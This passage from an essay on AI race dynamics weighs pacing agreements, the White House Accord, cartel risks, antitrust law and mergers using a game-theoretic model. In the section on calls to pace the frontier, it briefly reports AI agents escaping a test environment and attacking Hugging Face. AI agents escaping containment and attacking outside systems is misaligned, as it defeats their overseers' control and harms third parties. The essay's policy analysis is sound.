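In practice, companies would publish more slowly and less completely. With Gan's numbers, a developer that gained a three-month head start by delaying its releases would raise its chance of the prize from 33 to 39 percent. A company that kept some research entirely private would also have a reason to speed up again. Foreign rivals could read whatever the others published, a possibility Gan leaves out of the model. People who want to misuse the research could read it too. The model also assumes that contributing research costs nothing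 extra. If real companies had to pay for research and then give it away, each might leave too much of it to the others, including research that would benefit users.

Restraint by one developer achieves only 27 percent of what the common rule achieves. Even if its two rivals did not slow down, the probability would fall to about 61 percent, because one of the three sources of danger would be nearly gone. The rivals do slow down, from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, which lowers the probability further, to 57 percent.

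Gan's formulas imply that the restrained developer finishes about four years after its rivals and that its chance of winning the prize falls from 33 percent to about 1 percent. Its expected payoff drops by roughly a fifth, even though everyone is safer, while each rival's expected payoff roughly doubles.

A smaller slowdown could make rivals speed up. If one of three developers slows slightly, its rivals slow too only if the prize is worth more than three times the business each developer keeps anyway. With four developers, the prize must be worth more than eight times that business. But developers in this model choose their speed only once. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, where firms can watch each other, a visible stop can persuade a rival to follow.

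The 25 percent safety requirement is disappointing partly because developers respond to it by racing faster. Gan's results for more productive safety research suggest that the probability would have fallen to about 46 percent, instead of 53.6 percent, if developers had kept capabilities research at 50 percent of computing power. This faster racing offsets about a quarter of the benefit, but most of the remaining danger comes from the original pace. Adding a common rule on speed to the same requirement would lower the probability to 4.1 percent.

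Compliance with a common rule must be checked, because a developer that secretly broke it would improve its odds of winning the prize. Inspectors would have to distinguish capability research from customer service and safety work, and a company could relabel one as another. Foreign rivals may limit the delay to 12 months, but even then a common rule does better than any of the voluntary or safety-only measures.

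### The calls to pace the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed three steps. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, the first was to let outside evaluators such as METR work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. The second was coordination between companies, and the third was coordination between countries. Amodei argued for acting immediately because AI was speeding up the development of its successors, and because in July about 1,200 AI agents run by OpenAI had escaped from a test environment and hundreds of them had then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

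The evaluators have made the most visible progress, with METR's assessment of Anthropic in November. Giving evaluators such access also makes it harder for a company to race in secret, a problem that *Cooperating against Catastrophe* attributes to hidden capabilities.

Competition law has been an obstacle to coordination between companies. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, reports that Amodei asked for a waiver so that rival laboratories could discuss joint limits on their pace. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that companies could start work without waiting for an exemption. AI companies nevertheless approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026).

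Governments were no more welcoming. President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. The state-run newspaper China Daily objected to a "global AI-safety framework that excludes China". Amodei's essay had also called for widening America's lead, which gives China a reason to see pacing as a way of holding it back.

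### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document in which they agree to four layers of protection:

- internal controls on models during training and use
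- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor
- an independent committee of the company's board.

The Accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism, as Baker Botts points out.

Officials and the companies agreed on dates at a meeting on 3 December. The companies are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They are to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have the board committee review compliance by then.

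None of these milestones limits speed. In Gan's model, the Accord can lower the danger by improving safety work, but each developer gains as much as before from finishing early. The Accord therefore works more like the safety requirements in the table than like the common rule. Gan also notes that companies need not publish the audit results, so customers may be unable to reward safer companies. The audits could become more useful if a later law limited speed, because auditors who already knew a company's systems could check compliance more easily.

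### When a safety pact is also a cartel

A shared limit on speed can reduce the danger and still leave the public worse off. Developers who agree on a pace have reason to choose the one that maximises their joint profit, which doesn't include users' gains. In the earlier example of three developers building computing capacity, such an agreement would cut capacity from 100 units to 36. Developers would gain 16, but users would lose 48.

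On 18 September, four subscribers made a similar complaint in a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They argue that the companies made an illegal agreement that reduces what users get for their subscriptions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs accept that AI may be dangerous but do not want private companies to decide how to control it.

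Other critics suspect that the companies want protection from competition. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation plus an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse".

The suspicion is reasonable even if the danger is real, because a company can gain from a limit that also improves safety. Whether the public gains depends on how much danger the pact removes and how much useful work it stops. Suppose a few dangerous training runs in the capacity example produce 10 of the 140 in value to users and developers but cause an expected loss of 40 to everyone else.

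| Arrangement | Value to users and developers | Expected loss to others | Net value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Race | 140 | 40 | 100 |
| Pact that cuts all capacity to 36 and ends the dangerous runs | 108 | 0 | 108 |
| Limit on the dangerous runs only | 130 | 0 | 130 |

The broad pact is better than the race, but it gives up 22 for no gain in safety. If the expected loss were 20 instead of 40, the race would be worth 120 and the broad pact would do net harm, while the narrow limit would still be best.

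A limit on dangerous research can leave companies free to compete on price and service. But if the limit slows every developer by the same amount, it keeps the leader ahead, and a newcomer bound by it from the start might never catch up. Applying the limit only to work at or beyond the frontier would avoid this problem, though it would let more developers reach dangerous levels of capability.

Independent verification answers part of the objection. An evaluator with good access can confirm that a company has slowed its dangerous research and has not used the pact to withhold ordinary products. But deciding whether companies should have slowed down requires weighing users' losses against the public's safety, and an auditor hired by a developer is in a poor position to do that.

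A public body could set the pace instead, hear from users as well as companies, and let the limit expire unless there was still good evidence of danger. If the government also sold permits for the restricted work, it could collect the extra 16 that developers gain from the broad pact in the capacity example. Developers would then not profit from slowing down, so they would gain nothing by exaggerating the danger. Incumbents might still influence the regulator, as in any regulated industry, but they would have to do so more openly than in a private agreement.

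### What competition law allows

American competition law makes it much easier for AI companies to share safety findings than to agree on how fast to develop AI. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Holland & Knight warn that a pacing agreement could look like competitors restricting output or slowing innovation. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection, but only part of what a pacing agreement would need.

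Courts may also refuse to weigh safety against lost competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because it amounted to claiming that competition itself was unreasonable. Developers who say that competition makes AI unsafe would be making a similar argument.

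A European case shows why authorities distrust technical agreements between rivals. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million because they agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The companies could have built cleaner cars, and the agreement harmed the public as well as buyers. An agreement to slow dangerous AI research would be meant to protect the public but would restrict technical progress in much the same way. Loupia (2026) reports in *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* that American specialists fear the AI slowdown could amount to an illegal agreement between competitors.

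Officials have not ruled out narrower cooperation. Stanley Woodward, who leads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, invited AI companies to bring their concerns to the department, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. He pointed to a 2014 statement that allows companies to share technical information about cyberattacks. It is a good model for sharing information about dangerous flaws and how to fix them, but it does not settle whether rivals may agree on when to release their models.

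Most of the competition experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) oppose a formal antitrust exemption, but many would welcome official guidance. One says industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thinks the developers have shown they lack the right incentives and recommends regulating AI in advance.

A company can ask the Justice Department for a letter stating whether the department intends to challenge a plan. The department relaunched this service in July 2026, but a month later it withdrew a letter from 1987 (Lent and Schwartz, 2026, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*). Such a letter also cannot stop a private lawsuit like the subscribers' case.

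The subscribers may struggle to prove their case. Much of their complaint rests on executives publicly supporting the same idea, which is not necessarily an agreement. The subscribers may also need to show what they would have received without an agreement. In another case described in Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), a judge dismissed claims that Google's agreements had held back innovation in search, because the plaintiffs had no evidence that better search engines would have been available without those agreements.

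A speed limit set by law would avoid most of these problems, since companies that obey a public rule are not making a private agreement. American law also generally allows competitors to lobby together for such a rule.

### Mergers

A merger would leave fewer developers racing each other and end some of the duplicated work. In Gan's model, going from three developers to two lowers the probability of a catastrophe from 75 to 53 percent, or to about 56 percent if each developer adds a fixed amount of danger.

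But two developers without a common rule are still far more dangerous than three with one, and users would lose some of the benefits of competition. In the earlier market example, society was 0.5 better off with two companies than with three, but only because the third never paid its entry cost of 4. A merger cannot recover that money once a company has spent it, so it would leave society 3.5 worse off. Society might also lose an independent approach to research that could have succeeded where the others failed.

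Merger law makes it hard to defend a merger on safety grounds. American law forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition, and a court that followed the reasoning in the engineers' case would probably not accept slower innovation as a benefit. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that the European Commission has just overhauled its merger guidelines for the first time in 20 years, so companies have little experience of how it applies the new ones.

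A merger is also hard to undo if the danger turns out to be smaller than people feared. A government can lift a speed limit within weeks, but breaking up a company may be impossible in practice. According to Legal 500, a federal judge who had found that Google illegally monopolised parts of online advertising declined in September 2026 to make it sell its ad exchange, and imposed rules on its behaviour instead.
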